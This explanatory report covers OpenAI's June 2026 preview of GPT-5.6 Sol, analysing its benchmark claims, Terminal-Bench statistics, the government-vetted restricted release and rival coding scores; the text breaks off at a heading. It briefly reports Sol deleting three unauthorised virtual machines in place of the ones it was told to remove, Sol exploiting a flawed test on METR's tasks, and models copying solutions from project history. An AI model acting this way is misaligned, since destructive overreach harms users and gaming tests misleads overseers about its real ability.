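# GPT-5.6 Sol at its June 2026 preview: announced capabilities, benchmark results and model tiers

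## What did OpenAI announce on 26 June 2026?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026 and called it its strongest model yet. Sol is a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text and computer code to generate both. OpenAI also announced two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. At first, only about 20 organisations could use the three models, in what OpenAI called a limited preview. OpenAI released them to the public on 9 July.

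Most of the announcement's comparisons are with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous flagship. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-5.6: The System Card* (2026) that Sol would cost the same as GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol is no longer OpenAI's strongest model. The company has moved on to a GPT-6 generation, and *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* places that model just below GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's main rival in June was Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was so good at finding software flaws that malicious hackers could use it as a weapon. OpenAI compared Sol with Claude Mythos Preview, released in the spring, on a cybersecurity benchmark and with the newer Claude Mythos 5 on a coding benchmark. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June along with Claude Fable 5, which it pitched as a safer version of Mythos. Within days it took both offline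 to comply with a directive from President Donald Trump that barred foreign nationals from using them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), an Associated Press report. Sol's strongest competitors were therefore unavailable when OpenAI announced it.

### The vocabulary

OpenAI supported its claims mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that testers use to compare models. Older benchmarks mostly posed questions and marked the answers. The ones in this announcement mostly test the model as an agent, which works through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. A language model produces only text, so it needs software, called a harness, to carry out its commands and return the results. A better harness can raise a score without any change to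 the model, which is one reason two laboratories can get different scores for the same model.

Companies bill for a model's input and output by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word or part of one. OpenAI charges $30 per million tokens of Sol's output, so an agent that writes 100,000 tokens on a job costs $3 for the output alone. Much of that output may be reasoning the user didn't ask for, because models of this kind work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much reasoning they produce. More effort usually improves the answers but takes more tokens and time.

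GPT-5.6 added Max, a new highest level of reasoning effort, and Ultra, a mode in which several copies of the model, called subagents, work on parts of a task in parallel. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the level of reasoning effort and whether one copy of the model or several produced it.

OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.6 on the same day as the announcement. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's safety and capability tests.

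### The claims

OpenAI announced GPT‑5.6 Sol in a blog post, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The post's broadest claim is that Sol "is our strongest model yet". This compares Sol only with OpenAI's own earlier models, so it would be true even if a competitor had a better one. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna in Limited Preview* (2026) likewise reported Sol as OpenAI's strongest model to date. That distinction is easy to lose in retelling because the post's more specific claims don't all use the same basis for comparison.

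In coding, OpenAI claimed the best result yet reported on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work that requires planning, repeated attempts and the coordination of several tools. This was the strongest benchmark claim in the post. OpenAI's results put Sol ahead of every competitor, but without ultra mode its lead over Mythos 5 was less than a percentage point.

OpenAI made a more modest claim about biology, citing "broad improvements in biology workflows". It supported this with one benchmark, GeneBench v1, which covers long analyses in genomics and quantitative biology. Sol did better on it than GPT-5.5 and used fewer tokens, so it also cost less to run, since the two models have the same price per token. But OpenAI's text compared Sol's result only with GPT-5.5's, and one benchmark is weak evidence of "broad" improvements.

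OpenAI called Sol its most capable model yet for cybersecurity, again comparing it only with its own models, and cited two benchmarks. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, OpenAI described Sol as "competitive with" Mythos Preview, Anthropic's spring model, while using about a third of the output tokens. OpenAI therefore claims better efficiency than Mythos Preview, but not a lead over it, and makes no comparison here with the newer Mythos 5. On ExploitGym, which UC Berkeley researchers built with OpenAI and other leading laboratories, OpenAI reported that Sol, Terra and Luna all improve strongly as reasoning effort rises, which compares each model with itself at a lower setting.

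OpenAI judged that Sol does not reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Critical is the more serious of the framework's two capability thresholds, above High. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not put together a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model is better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks from start to finish. It added that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

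In a post on X the same day, OpenAI (2026) wrote that Sol is "a step function better than GPT-5.5", a phrase that was repeated more widely than anything in the blog post. A step function in mathematics jumps between levels instead of rising gradually, so the phrase implies a larger improvement than is usual between versions. OpenAI gave no measure of that improvement. The closest wording in the blog post is "broader step change in capabilities", which OpenAI gives as a reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release. Mowshowitz thought the "step function" description seemed accurate, but he also concluded from the system card that Sol was still short of Mythos. The two judgements are compatible because OpenAI's phrase compares Sol only with GPT-5.5.

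OpenAI described GPT-5.6 differently to other audiences. On its developer forum, in *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, it wrote of "new high-water marks" on some of its most challenging evaluations and referred to Mythos Preview only as "another leading frontier system". For biology, it replaced GeneBench with tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and reported that GPT-5.6 scored about nine percentage points above GPT-5.5 on one of them. OpenAI made its broadest claim on a help page, *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, where it wrote that the GPT-5.6 family "advances the frontier" in software engineering, computer use, professional knowledge work, scientific research and cybersecurity. The blog post contains no results for computer use or professional knowledge work, so that part of the claim had little public support in June.

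### What OpenAI published and what it held back

Roughly half of the blog post is about safeguards. The part on capabilities has only a few paragraphs and a handful of charts covering the four benchmarks. OpenAI plotted scores against output tokens, waiting time and cost, which is more informative than a row of bars because it shows how much of each a higher score requires. In the footnotes, OpenAI explained that it estimated waiting times and costs from its models' behavior in production and from offline simulation, and warned that real results may vary substantially. Where it had no such figures for a model, it drew a flat dotted line, so readers can compare that model's score with Sol's but not its efficiency.

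The system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), is far longer. It covers harmful content, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), health questions, factual errors, unwanted behaviour in agents, and the tests behind the Preparedness ratings. OpenAI rated all three models High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and below High in AI self-improvement. It also plotted performance as a curve against reasoning effort, since a single score would have hidden the effort involved. OpenAI tested recent snapshots of its older models for the card, so their scores may differ slightly from those published at launch.

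OpenAI reported in the card that in agentic coding, Sol goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 does, though still rarely. In one case from OpenAI's internal use, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a remote server). Sol could not find them, picked three others without asking, and ran the destructive clean-up on those. OpenAI's decision to include these unflattering findings gives some reason to take the rest of the card seriously.

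OpenAI disclosed very little about how it made the models. The system card describes the sources of training data only in general terms, as public internet data, data from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. It says the models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs so that it produces more like them. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, lists the parameter count (the usual measure of a model's size), the architecture, and the training data and methods as undisclosed, and describes this as OpenAI's usual practice. Without those facts, an outsider can't tell how much of Sol's improvement comes from a bigger model, better training, or longer reasoning when the model is used.

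OpenAI also held back results. It described the benchmarks in the blog post as a preview of performance and promised an "expanded suite" of evaluations and an updated system card for the general release. It had chosen the June results to highlight improvements in coding, biology and cybersecurity, so they could not show whether there were ordinary tasks on which Sol had barely improved.

### The restricted preview

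The preview was small because the US government asked for it to be. Earlier in June, Trump had signed an executive order setting up a framework under which developers could voluntarily let federal agencies vet their most advanced AI systems for up to 30 days before release. The framework was still unfinished when OpenAI was ready to launch. OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and at the government's request started with what it called trusted partners. Accounts differ slightly on who chose them. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the government had approved each one individually. That fits what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told his staff, that the government would be "approving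 access customer by customer". *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) quotes the remark from the news site The Information. OpenAI publicly objected to the arrangement becoming a long-term default.

Partners accessed the models through the API, which lets a customer's own software call a model, or through Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The models were not available in ChatGPT. There was no waiting list, and individuals could not apply. The preview lasted 13 days. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran the government's review, and OpenAI released all three models publicly on 9 July, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*.

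For those 13 days hardly anyone could check the claims, because reproducing a benchmark score requires running the model. Only about 20 organisations could do that, and OpenAI had not named them. Findings from a few outside groups that had tested Sol were public. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* calls independent confirmation "scarce" and lists only SecureBio's biology tests and an inconclusive evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that measures how long AI systems can work on their own. It omits Irregular, a security firm whose results on hacking tasks OpenAI included in the system card. None of the three had set out to check the Terminal-Bench or GeneBench scores.

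Comparing Sol with its rivals was harder still. On the day of the announcement, Fable 5 was offline, and the government let Mythos 5 return, but only to about 100 companies and federal agencies. To compare Sol and Mythos 5 in the same harness and at a known level of effort, an independent tester would have needed to be among the few with access to both. Most early verdicts therefore came from people who had read about Sol but not used it. Mowshowitz said he was working from the system card, which he called the best hint available before a general release, and wrote that he looked forward to trying the model once he had access.

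## What did the Terminal-Bench 2.1 record measure, and how large was the lead?

Terminal-Bench 2.1 measures how often an agent completes computer tasks by typing commands, without human help. OpenAI reported that Sol completed 88.8% of the benchmark's 89 tasks, against 88.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a difference of less than one task. Sol reached 91.9% in ultra mode, about three and a half tasks ahead of Mythos 5, but that mode used four agents working together.

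### The tasks

A terminal is a text window in which a user types commands instead of clicking icons. Programmers use it to install software, run programs, move files and manage remote servers. It suits language models because everything in it is text. Coding products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code do much of their work through a terminal.

Stanford University and the Laude Institute jointly run Terminal-Bench, and nearly 100 developers contributed to the original version, according to Snorkel AI, a company that builds data sets and benchmarks. For version 2.0, the makers wanted a test on which the leading models would score below 50%. They dropped the easiest tasks and some whose results were no longer reproducible, such as downloading a YouTube video, which depended on the site's changing defences against bots.

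*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes the remaining 89 tasks as covering 16 categories, including software engineering, security, scientific computing, data science and games. They range from easy to hard. Examples from Harbor, the software framework that runs the benchmark, include assembling proteins for synthesis, debugging code and resolving security vulnerabilities.

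*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the four parts of each task: an instruction in ordinary language, a container, a set of test programs and a reference solution. The container is an isolated computing environment with its own files and software, so every attempt starts from the same state. A person wrote the reference solution, which shows that the task is possible. When the agent finishes, the test programs check the container's final state, regardless of how the agent reached it.

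Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, includes one of the tasks on its results page, *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). The agent must use fastText, an open-source tool for classifying text, to train a model on a folder of Yelp reviews. The model must be smaller than 150 megabytes, classify at least 62% of reviews correctly in a private test set, and be saved under a particular file name.

An agent would probably first list the folder's contents and read a few reviews to see how they are stored. It would then convert them to fastText's format and train a first model. Since it can't see the private test set, it needs to hold back some of the reviews to estimate the model's accuracy. Meeting both the accuracy and size requirements is difficult because a model that stores more words and phrases is usually more accurate but also larger. If the first model is 400 megabytes, the agent has to compress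 it or train a smaller one, then check that the accuracy is still high enough. Finally, it saves the file in the right place.

Vals AI gives credit for a task only if every test passes. A very accurate model of 151 megabytes therefore scores zero, and so does a perfect model saved under the wrong file name. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks passed. It can include passes that an agent got by exploiting a flaw in a test, which METR (2026) caught Sol doing on METR's own tasks.

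Sources disagree about how well the benchmark represents a programmer's job. Vals AI chose it partly because it considers the tasks typical of what software engineers do in a terminal. *TerminalWorld* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, argues that tasks in such tests often differ from developers' real work, so a high score may not show competence at routine jobs. The fastText task gives some support to both views, because engineers do train and compress models but are seldom told the exact size, accuracy and file name in advance.

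### What version 2.1 changed

Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1 on 6 May, seven weeks before OpenAI previewed Sol. The new version fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Nine of them relied on something from the internet that had changed since the makers built the task. Eight others gave the agent too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. The rest had instructions that didn't match their tests. One task, for example, asked for a database query in PostgreSQL but its tests expected a different dialect, Spark SQL, so a good agent that followed the instructions would have failed.

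Harbor's page counts 26 modified tasks instead of 28, and adds that some of the changes made the tests harder to cheat.

The repairs raised most scores. Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared 19 agents on the two versions in *Benchmarks as Software* and found gains of up to 12 percentage points. The order of the agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order), so the faults in version 2.0 had held most agents back without favouring any of them much. Because the repairs raised scores, Sol's 88.8% isn't comparable with scores on version 2.0, and some of the apparent progress between early and mid-2026 came from the repairs.

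Since the fixes, each task has been solved by at least one agent. A score close to 100% is therefore possible in principle, and an agent's failures are more likely to come from its own limitations than from flaws in the benchmark.

### Harness, time and computing power

Terminal-Bench comes with its own harness, Terminus 2, which works with any model and sends the model's keystrokes to an open terminal session. Companies also build harnesses for their own models, as OpenAI did with Codex.

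Changing the harness can move a score by more than changing the model. Buchanan and colleagues kept the OpenAI model the same, switched from Codex to Terminus 2, and saw accuracy fall by as much as 29.9 points. The gap closed when they allowed more time for each task, because the models could do the work in either harness but ran out of time more often in Terminus 2. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that, at the new version's launch, GPT-5.4 scored 77.3% in Codex and 54.8% in Terminus 2.

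Even two runs with the same model and the same named harness can get very different scores. The benchmark's leaderboard, as reproduced by Snorkel AI, lists GPT-5.5 in Codex at 83.2%, but Vals AI got 57.3% with the same combination. Differences in software version, settings or time could all have contributed, but readers can't tell from the percentages alone.

Because time matters so much, the makers require every leaderboard entry to use the same limits. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explained the rule after the developer of an agent named OB-1 had altered the limits. The developer said it had not known that this counted as cheating, and resubmitted scores obtained under the correct limits. Sol does not appear in Snorkel AI's copy of the leaderboard, which has entries as late as September 2026. Nothing suggests that OpenAI changed the limits, but its 88.8% is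 the company's own result, not a leaderboard entry.

Scores also depend on the computing resources available to the container. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for version 2.0 with the same Claude model and harness under six resource allowances. The model scored 6 points higher under the most generous allowance than under the strictest, partly because strict limits shut down some containers over brief spikes in memory use. Extra memory also let the agent succeed with methods that would otherwise have failed. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of data-science software, and under tight limits the container ran out of memory before the agent had written any of its solution. Other models avoided this by writing the mathematics from scratch.

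Anthropic concluded that readers should be sceptical of score differences below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but its warning applies equally to its own scores.

### The scores OpenAI reported

OpenAI published Terminal-Bench scores twice, in a chart on 26 June and in a table on 9 July. The two give the same scores for Sol, Mythos 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but different scores for several other models.

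| Model | June chart | July table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ultra mode | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82.5% or 84.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5% or 84.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% (most likely) | 85.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.3% (most likely) | 83.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 70.7% | 70.7% |

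Some figures in the June column are uncertain because press reports disagree. Buntz (2026), in R&D World's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, put GPT-5.5 at 88.0%, which would mean that Sol had barely improved on its predecessor. The magazine's redrawn chart, *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026), also has GPT-5.5 at 88.0%, with Mythos 5 at 84.3% and Fable 5 at 83.4%. Other outlets read OpenAI's chart differently. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Claude Mythos rival GPT-5.6 Sol under government access* has Mythos 5 at 88.0% and Fable 5 at 84.3%. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5* (2026) also has Mythos 5 at 88.0%, and the Japanese publisher gihyo.jp's *OpenAI⁠GPT-5.6ファミリーを限定プレビュー* has GPT-5.5 at 83.4%.

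Both versions contain the same three scores, 88.0, 84.3 and 83.4, but attach them to different models. R&D World probably matched the bars to the wrong names. A separate table from R&D World (2026), based on the companies' own documents, supports this explanation. It lists Mythos 5 at 88.0%, Fable 5 at 84.3% and GPT-5.5 at 83.4%. Sol's improvement on GPT-5.5 in the June chart was therefore 5.4 points, not 0.8.

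R&D World's chart also puts the cheapest model, Luna, at 84.3% and Terra at 82.5%. Those two labels may also be swapped, since Terra scored higher than Luna in July.

OpenAI's own July table gives nine Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores for ten models, which makes the figure for Fable 5 slightly uncertain. The missing score is almost certainly Mythos Preview's, because R&D World's table has no Terminal-Bench 2.1 result for that model, and the 83.1% then belongs to Fable 5. On that reading, GPT-5.5 gained 2.2 points in two weeks and Fable 5 lost 1.2. Terra gained at least 3. OpenAI's post does not explain these changes, each of which is larger than Sol's lead over Mythos 5. If they came from new runs, rerunning the benchmark can change a score by more than that lead.

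OpenAI's chart also seems to combine rivals' scores from several sources, produced with at least three harnesses. The 88.0% for Mythos 5 matches Anthropic's own figure, obtained with the mini-SWE-agent harness. The 78.9% for Opus 4.8 matches the leaderboard's result in Claude Code, although Anthropic reports 82.7% for that model. Gemini's 70.7% matches a run in Terminus 2 from the launch of version 2.1. OpenAI's footnotes give the harness and number of runs for ExploitBench, but not for Terminal-Bench.

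### How much a lead of 0.8 points means

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, so each is worth about 1.1 percentage points. Sol's score corresponds to 79 tasks. Its 0.8-point lead over Mythos 5 is about seven tenths of a task, and ultra's 3.9-point lead is about three and a half tasks.

A score can include a fraction of a task only if a company averages several runs of the benchmark. Anthropic averaged five attempts, according to Digital Applied (2026). OpenAI must have done something similar for ultra, because no whole number of tasks out of 89 comes to 91.9%.

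The 89 tasks stand in for the far larger number of jobs that someone might want done in a terminal. A different 89 would have produced a different score, and the standard error estimates how different. If the tasks were a random sample, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* tasks would be

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.888 × 0.112 / 89) ≈ 0.033,

or 3.3 percentage points. A range of two standard errors on either side, the usual rough allowance, runs from about 82% to 95%. The uncertainty about a difference between two models is larger still, because both scores are uncertain. For Sol and Mythos 5 it is nearly 5 points, about six times the size of the lead. Even ultra's 3.9-point lead is smaller than one standard error, which for that comparison is about 4.5 points. The makers picked the tasks deliberately and not at random, so these figures are only a guide, but they give the right scale.

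The calculation is also too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats the two models as if they had faced different tasks, when both faced the same 89. If the tasks happen to be easy, they raise both models' scores, and the luck cancels out. A paired comparison accounts for this by looking only at the tasks on which the models' results differed.

In a simplified example, Sol solves 79 tasks and Mythos 5 solves 78. They might have the same result on 80 tasks, with Sol alone solving five of the other nine and Mythos 5 alone solving four. Chance could easily produce that split, so it would be no reason to prefer either model. In the best case for ultra, it solved everything Mythos 5 did and four more tasks. If the two systems were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and all four would go the same way one time in eight. That is suggestive, but researchers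 normally require a probability of one in twenty or less. A paired comparison needs the results for each task, and OpenAI's posts give only totals.

Repeated runs deal with another source of error. An agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, because models generate text partly at random and one early choice can change the course of a long task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, measured this with 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the run chosen. Scores still varied when the deliberate randomness in text generation was set to zero.

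Averaging five runs would cut that noise by more than half. With enough runs, a steady lead of three or four tasks could become convincing evidence that one system is better at these 89 tasks. It would still be weak evidence of how the systems compare on other tasks, because only a larger benchmark or a second one would add new tasks.

### What independent runs found

The most useful independent results come from Vals AI, which ran many models in the same harness, Terminus 2. As of October 2026, Sol scored 85.8%, Fable 5 80.5% and GPT-5.5 76.4%. The percentages fit three attempts at each task, which would mean 229 successes out of 267 for Sol and 215 for Fable 5. Sol's lead of more than 9 points over its predecessor, GPT-5.5, is larger than in either of OpenAI's own comparisons and is good evidence of progress on terminal work.

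Vals AI has no result for Mythos 5, the model whose score Sol needed to beat. Fable 5 is a partial substitute, since it uses the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered the safeguards, which switched the rest of the task to the weaker Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5 in those tests. If the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score by about as much in Vals AI's tests, Mythos 5 would have scored around 84%, within two points of Sol. This estimate is very rough, but it also suggests a near tie.

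Outside results for the two cheaper models are well below OpenAI's. Terra scored 78.4% on the leaderboard and 77.5% with Vals AI, against 87.4% in OpenAI's July table. Luna scored 75.7% and 79.0%, against 84.7%. Sol scored only 3 points lower with Vals AI than with OpenAI. All three models scored highest in OpenAI's own tests, as one would expect if a company knows best how to run its own models. This is a further reason not to compare OpenAI's figures closely with anyone else's.

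The same problem affects comparisons with newer models. GPT-6 Astra, a later and stronger OpenAI model, scored 87.4% on the leaderboard, below the 88.8% OpenAI reported for Sol. In Vals AI's tests, where both models used Terminus 2, Astra was ahead by 1.5 points. The best result there was 87.6%, from Claude Opus 5.5. Models several months newer than Sol have gained very little because Terminal-Bench 2.1 has few tasks left that the best models regularly fail. Vals AI no longer runs it on new models.

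Sol's lead over Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 did not carry over to the harder versions, which leave more room for differences between models. On version 3.0, Snorkel AI lists Sol at 34.6% and Fable 5 at 34.1%. On version 4.0, Fable 5 scored 42.0% and Sol 37.3%, according to figures from Anthropic that Vellum, a software company, reproduced.

### How max and ultra work

At max, Sol gets more time than at xhigh, the next level down. A single agent still works through the task one step at a time, but it can consider more approaches before choosing one, check its result more and revise its work. In the fastText task, that might mean training a model, finding it too large, comparing several ways to shrink it and testing each in turn. The drawback is that each extra step uses up some of the fixed time Terminal-Bench allows.

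In ultra mode, a lead agent, which OpenAI calls the root agent, coordinates the subagents, and the system combines their results. Ultra mode uses four agents by default. On the fastText task, they could try four settings at once, while a single agent would have to try them one after another. Four agents use more tokens than one, so the user pays more for a better or faster result.

A search through many websites is easy to divide among agents, because each can read different pages. A repair in which each step depends on the previous one is harder to divide, though other agents can still test alternative explanations of the fault.

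OpenAI published results with and without ultra on three benchmarks. BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find hard-to-locate information on the web, and SEC-Bench Pro is a cybersecurity test.

| Benchmark | Sol | Sol, ultra mode | Gain in points | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8% | 91.9% | 3.1 | 28% |
| BrowseComp | 90.4% | 92.2% | 1.8 | 19% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 71.2% | 74.3% | 3.1 | 11% |

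The last column shows what share of Sol's remaining failures ultra removed. That share was largest on Terminal-Bench, where a single agent failed about ten tasks and ultra about seven. Time limits may partly explain this. Buchanan and colleagues found that agents often fail these tasks because they run out of time, and four agents can do more than one in the same time. OpenAI hasn't tested that explanation, and a difference of about three tasks is too small to support a firm conclusion.

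The gains in the table are modest for a fourfold increase in agents, but ultra is also meant to save time. In OpenAI's charts of score against waiting time, teams of agents reached a given score sooner than a single agent did on all three benchmarks. OpenAI also tried 16 agents on BrowseComp and SEC-Bench Pro. The waiting times count only the root agent, whereas the token and cost figures include every agent. This is reasonable because the user waits for the root agent to finish but pays for all of them.

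### A team against a single model

OpenAI put ultra's 91.9%, which several copies of the model achieved together, in the same chart as scores from rival models that worked alone. There is a good case for allowing this. Customers can use ultra, and they care whether a job gets done, not how many copies of the model worked on it. Terminal-Bench has always ranked combinations of a model and a harness, and a harness that starts several agents differs only in degree from one that helps a single agent plan its work or recover from mistakes. OpenAI also labelled the score as ultra's and gave Sol's ordinary score beside it.

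The objection is that only ultra used multiple agents in this comparison, and a rival's model might gain as much or more from three extra agents. Anthropic had no multi-agent Terminal-Bench score to compare with ultra's. The multi-agent tests in its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 cover BrowseComp and ProgramBench, a coding benchmark. The 3.9-point gap between ultra and Mythos 5 therefore combines the difference between the models with the effect of adding agents. OpenAI's own figures suggest that the added agents account for most of the gap, since 3.1 of the 3.9 points appeared only when OpenAI switched ultra on.

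The 91.9% is a legitimate record, the best result that anyone had reported with any system, but it isn't evidence that Sol is a stronger model than Mythos 5. The fairer figures for comparing the two models are 88.8% and 88.0%, which are too close to show which is stronger.

On BrowseComp, where both companies have published scores for single agents and for teams, the leader depends on which scores are compared. Sol beat Mythos 5 by 90.4% to 88.0% with one agent each. Mythos 5 led by 93.3% to 92.2% with teams, although the companies may have used different numbers of agents. R&D World's table had included Anthropic's 93.3% in June, but in July OpenAI called ultra's 92.2% a new state of the art, and its table listed only the single-agent 88% for Mythos 5.

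## Did GPT-5.6 Sol lead on other coding tests?

OpenAI reported three further coding results when it released Sol to the public on 9 July. Sol led on two of them and lost the third, SWE-Bench Pro, by 15 points. In June, OpenAI had published only the Terminal-Bench score for coding. OpenAI's July table gives these scores for the other three tests:

| Model | Coding Agent Index | DeepSWE v1.1 | SWE-Bench Pro |
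|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 | 72.7% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.4 | 69.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.6 | 67.2% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 67% | 59.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | none | none | 80.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | none | none | 77.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 77.2 | 69.7% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5 | 59% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.7 | 11.8% | 54.2% |

Mythos 5 has no score on the two tests where Sol came first, so Sol's leads there are over Fable 5, the version with stricter safeguards. OpenAI claimed records on the Coding Agent Index, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, but these tests overlap because the index averages three benchmarks, including DeepSWE and a version of Terminal-Bench.

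### The Coding Agent Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, runs the Coding Agent Index. The index's third benchmark, SWE-Atlas-QnA, consists of questions about a repository, the full set of files in a software project. According to the company's *Benchmarks de agentes de programación*, the three benchmarks count equally, and each agent gets three attempts at every task. The company tests each model inside a coding product, so the index compares Sol in Codex with Fable 5 in Claude Code.

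Sol came first on all three benchmarks, though it tied with Grok 4.5 on SWE-Atlas-QnA, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). Sol also cost about 40% less per task than Fable 5. Artificial Analysis was not fully independent, since it had helped OpenAI evaluate the models before release, but it used the same index to rank OpenAI's competitors.

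Index scores depend heavily on which benchmarks are included. Until mid-June, the index used a selection of SWE-Bench Pro tasks in place of DeepSWE. Artificial Analysis removed them because some models had copied the correct solution from a project's history instead of working it out, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The change raised GPT-5.5's index score from 65 to 76. GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks and between 64 and 84 on the other tests, and replacing a 31 with a 64 raises an average of three scores by 11 points.

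The old mix of benchmarks might have put Sol behind Fable 5. By a rough calculation, replacing the DeepSWE scores in OpenAI's table with the SWE-Bench Pro scores would lower Sol's index from 80 to about 77.3 and raise Fable 5's from 77.2 to about 80.6. Fable 5 would then lead by about as much as Sol actually did. Whether Sol was the best coding model on this index therefore depends on which of the two benchmarks is the better test.

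Artificial Analysis has since changed the index again. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes version 2.1, which uses a newer Terminal-Bench and replaces DeepSWE with FrontierCode-AA 2.0. Sol's score of 80 therefore isn't comparable with current scores.

### DeepSWE

DeepSWE consists of 113 programming tasks in 91 open-source projects. In each task, an agent has to make a substantial change to a project, working alone and without internet access. The research organisation Epoch AI says the makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The makers also wrote the grading programs by hand to check what the finished software does, so an agent can pass with a solution very different from theirs.

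Datacurve, the company behind the benchmark, reports that its solutions average 668 lines of code, compared with about 120 in SWE-Bench Pro. Datacurve builds training data for difficult coding work (AI Engineer, 2026), so it has a commercial interest in showing that older tests are inadequate.

When Datacurve released the DeepSWE benchmark in May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with 70%, sixteen points ahead of its nearest competitor, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Fable 5 took the lead in June. The updated leaderboard, *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), put it at 70%, give or take 4 points, and GPT-5.5 at 67%, give or take 6. Fable 5 cost three times as much per task, $21.63 against $7.23.

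Sol's 72.7% is three points above Fable 5's score, or between three and four tasks out of 113. That is within the leaderboard's margin for Fable 5, which covers only the variation between repeated runs. The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. The Terminal-Bench calculation above gives a standard error of about 6 points for the difference between the two models, though a paired comparison would probably reduce it. OpenAI's figures alone can't establish that Sol was better, but Artificial Analysis also found Sol ahead on DeepSWE in its own runs, which makes a small real lead more likely.

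Anthropic now reports DeepSWE results too. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE v1.1* lists Anthropic's own figure of 74.3% for Fable 5.2, which was released in November. That is 1.6 points above Sol's score from July.

### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that produces data and tests for AI developers, released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. The benchmark's tasks come from changes that programmers made to existing projects. An agent receives the project as it was before the change, with a written description of the problem and the requirements, and has to write a patch, a set of code edits. Tests that the agent can't see check that the patch does what the original change did and that everything else still works.

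The full benchmark has 1,865 problems from 41 repositories, and *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) estimates that some would take a professional engineer hours or days. Companies usually report results on the public part, which has 731 problems from 11 repositories. When the benchmark launched, the best models solved about 23% of these public problems, according to Scale Labs.

Sol scored 64.6%, 5 points more than GPT-5.5 but well below Fable 5's 80%. It also scored below the 69.2% of Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that Sol beat by almost 14 points on DeepSWE. Chance can't explain the gap between Sol and Fable 5, which is more than six times the standard error of the difference (about 2.3 points with 731 tasks).

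### OpenAI's audit

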